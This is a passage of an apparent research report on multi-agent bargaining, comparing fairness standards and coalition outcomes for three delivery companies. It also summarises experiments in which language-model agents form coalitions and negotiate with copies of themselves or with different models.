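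Under Okada's rules, the three-carrier game has only one set of stationary equilibrium payoffs, so companies that all learned a stationary equilibrium would have compatible expectations even if they trained separately. They could still differ in whom they invite, but the effect would be small. At a γ of 0.95, company 1 might always invite company 3 in one training run while company 2 does so 69% of the time, and the roles might be reversed in another. If company 2 from the first run met company 1 from the second, company 3 would be left out about 20% of the time instead of 10%, and the average loss would grow by only 0.012.

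More serious trouble arises only if the companies learned something else. Their owners may have given them a fairness rule, or training may have stopped when offers were nearly equal. They may also have learned to reward and punish past behaviour.

As an illustration, not an experiment, suppose each company's owner picked whichever of three familiar standards pays it most:

| Standard | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 |
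|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | **0.457** | 0.342 | 0.082 |
| Equilibrium among very patient companies | 0.380 | **0.380** | 0.120 |
| Equal shares for all three | 0.293 | 0.293 | **0.293** |

Each row adds up to 0.88, apart from rounding, so any of the standards would work if all three companies followed it. The demands in bold add up to 1.13, and no smaller coalition can meet its members' demands either:

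| Coalition | Demands | Gain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.130 | 0.88 | 0.250 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.837 | 0.76 | 0.077 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.750 | 0.24 | 0.510 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.673 | 0.01 | 0.663 |

If nobody gives way, all three get nothing. Companies 1 and 2 are closest to agreement, so the easiest compromise leaves out company 3. For example, if company 1 accepted 0.380, the two could sign immediately.

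Company 3 could also make a deal possible by accepting 0.043, about a third of its equilibrium payoff. Companies 1 and 2 want 0.837 between them, which they can't earn as a pair but could then get from the grand coalition. A third player can therefore make up the difference between what two others want and what they can earn together, which is impossible in a two-player game.

Lists of acceptable standards work less well with three parties. If two companies each accept two of the three standards, their lists must overlap. Three companies' lists need not have anything in common:

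- Company 1 accepts the Shapley value or the equilibrium.
- Company 2 accepts the equilibrium or equal shares.
- Company 3 accepts equal shares or the Shapley value.

No single standard suits all three companies, although every pair shares one. A program that matched standards by name would let companies 1 and 2 sign at 0.380 each, which would lose the 0.12 that company 3 adds. A program that compared amounts would do better, because company 3 is willing to take its Shapley value of 0.082 and so should also accept the 0.120 it would get in the equilibrium.

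### When agents can choose their partners

An agent that can't agree with one partner can turn to another whose standard is compatible. How much this helps depends on whether the partners are interchangeable. Suppose each agent follows one of three standards at random and never agrees with an agent that follows a different one:

| Who has to agree | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|
| The only two agents | 33% |
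| Any two of three agents | 78% |
| All three agents | 11% |

The middle row describes Bachrach and colleagues' parliament, in which any two of the three parties can govern. Being able to choose a partner makes a deal much more likely, but two thirds of the time the third party is left out because its standard differs from the other two parties' standard. It might have the fairest standard and still earn nothing. Owners who notice this could switch their agents to the most common standard.

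Delivery company 3 is a poor substitute for company 2, so being able to choose between them protects company 1 very little. The other two companies can easily do without company 3.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether language models can settle into stable groups. Six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, divided themselves into teams to answer questions. In each round, the agents considered whether to move, and one could change teams. A grouping counted as stable if no agent said it would rather be elsewhere. The agents reached a stable grouping in 41.8% of episodes when they were simply asked for their preference, and in 73.2% when they were prompted to compare skills, expected performance and coordination costs.

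With the longer prompt, the researchers also compared mixed groups with groups based on a single model:

| Agents | Stable | Same preference when asked again | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 only | 78.5% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude 3 only | 81.2% | 89% | 74% |
| Llama 3 only | 62.3% | 78% | 68% |
| Mixed | 73.2% | 86% | 81% |

The average stability of the three single-model groups is 74.0%, almost the same as for the mixed group. Mixing models therefore did not seem to add instability. The result may be weak evidence about normative disagreement, because every agent received the same prompt. The agents also chose only their partners and not how to divide each team's value, which the rules split equally.

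Agents can reach a stable result without choosing well. The published formula subtracts 0.15 from an agent's value when it works alone and 0.37 from the joint value of a pair. With the published skill scores, every agent would earn at least 0.51 alone and at most 0.20 in any team, so the only stable arrangement should be for every agent to work alone. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the models accepted their groups, whether or not those groups were the best ones. All three models date from 2024.

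### Mixed pairs of newer language models

Yao and colleagues compared pairs of identical models with mixed pairs in their game about shared resources. The figures show combined earnings as a percentage of the maximum:

| Pair | Strongly conflicting goals | Fully compatible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-5 mini | 68.2% | 94.0% |
| Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.7% | 91.1% |
| Two Qwen 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 76.1% |
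| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% | 85.1% |

When goals conflicted, every mixed pair did at least as well as either of its models did with a copy of itself. The opposite happened to Stastny and colleagues' agents. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help when two agents want the same resources. Claude and GPT-5 mini asked for more than the supply in 10.6% of rounds, compared with 30.0% and 22.7% when each was paired with a copy of itself.

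However, self-play means different things in the two experiments. Two copies of a language model have not practised negotiating with each other, so they have no private convention that would fail with an unfamiliar partner. Different language models have also learned from much of the same text, which may give them shared habits.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence of such habits. Four Llama and Qwen models played a version of the concert game in every mixed pairing. In 11 of 12 pairings, they settled mostly or entirely on the first player's preferred option, whichever model had that role. That option was also listed first, so the models may simply have chosen whatever came first. Either habit would prevent a breakdown, but the second player would get its less preferred option every time.

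Exchanging messages helps in some games but not in others. In Yao and colleagues' game with strongly conflicting goals, pairs of copies earned 18.0% of the maximum without messages and 63.2% with them. But GPT-4o coordinated better without messages when it played a repeated version of the concert game in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025).

The goal an owner gives an agent can also matter. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that language models acting for drivers agreed in 750 of 1,080 trials. Settings with fairness-oriented agents generally produced more agreements than those where both agents were aggressive. In one failed negotiation, the two sides' numerical demands moved further apart as they argued.

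Larger comparisons don't yet show how often pairs of different models fail to reach a deal. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models negotiate with copies of themselves and with one another. They measured how much value copies created together in a job-offer negotiation, but used other scenarios to rank the models by the share they won from rivals. Because the scenarios differed, the results can't show whether pairing different models lowers the chance of a deal.

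People may find the adjustment harder. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Manning and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with language models in trading games with several players. The models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted. People's offers followed fairness norms but were refused more often.

### Agreeing on a standard before training

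Owners could avoid the problem by agreeing on a training method in advance. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this with Other-Play, a method that discourages agents from adopting arbitrary conventions. They wrote 22 versions of the program, discarded the 11 whose agents played poorly even with their training partners, and paired agents from the rest. Agents from different versions scored 4.85 together, compared with 4.89 for separately trained agents from the same version. Owners who agree on the method may therefore not need identical software.

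These agents shared a reward, so their owners had no reason to prefer one convention to another. For the delivery companies, choosing a standard is itself a bargaining problem. On the example map, company 1 would receive 0.164 less under equal shares than under the Shapley value, while company 3 would receive 0.211 more.

Companies might agree on a standard more easily if they chose it before seeing the map. In Mak and colleagues' simulations, each company is as likely as the others to be the weak one in the next negotiation. At that point, each would expect a third of the total under any of the three standards and would have little reason to argue over which to use. Real companies usually know whether they tend to be in the strong position, and the more certain they are, the less choosing early helps.
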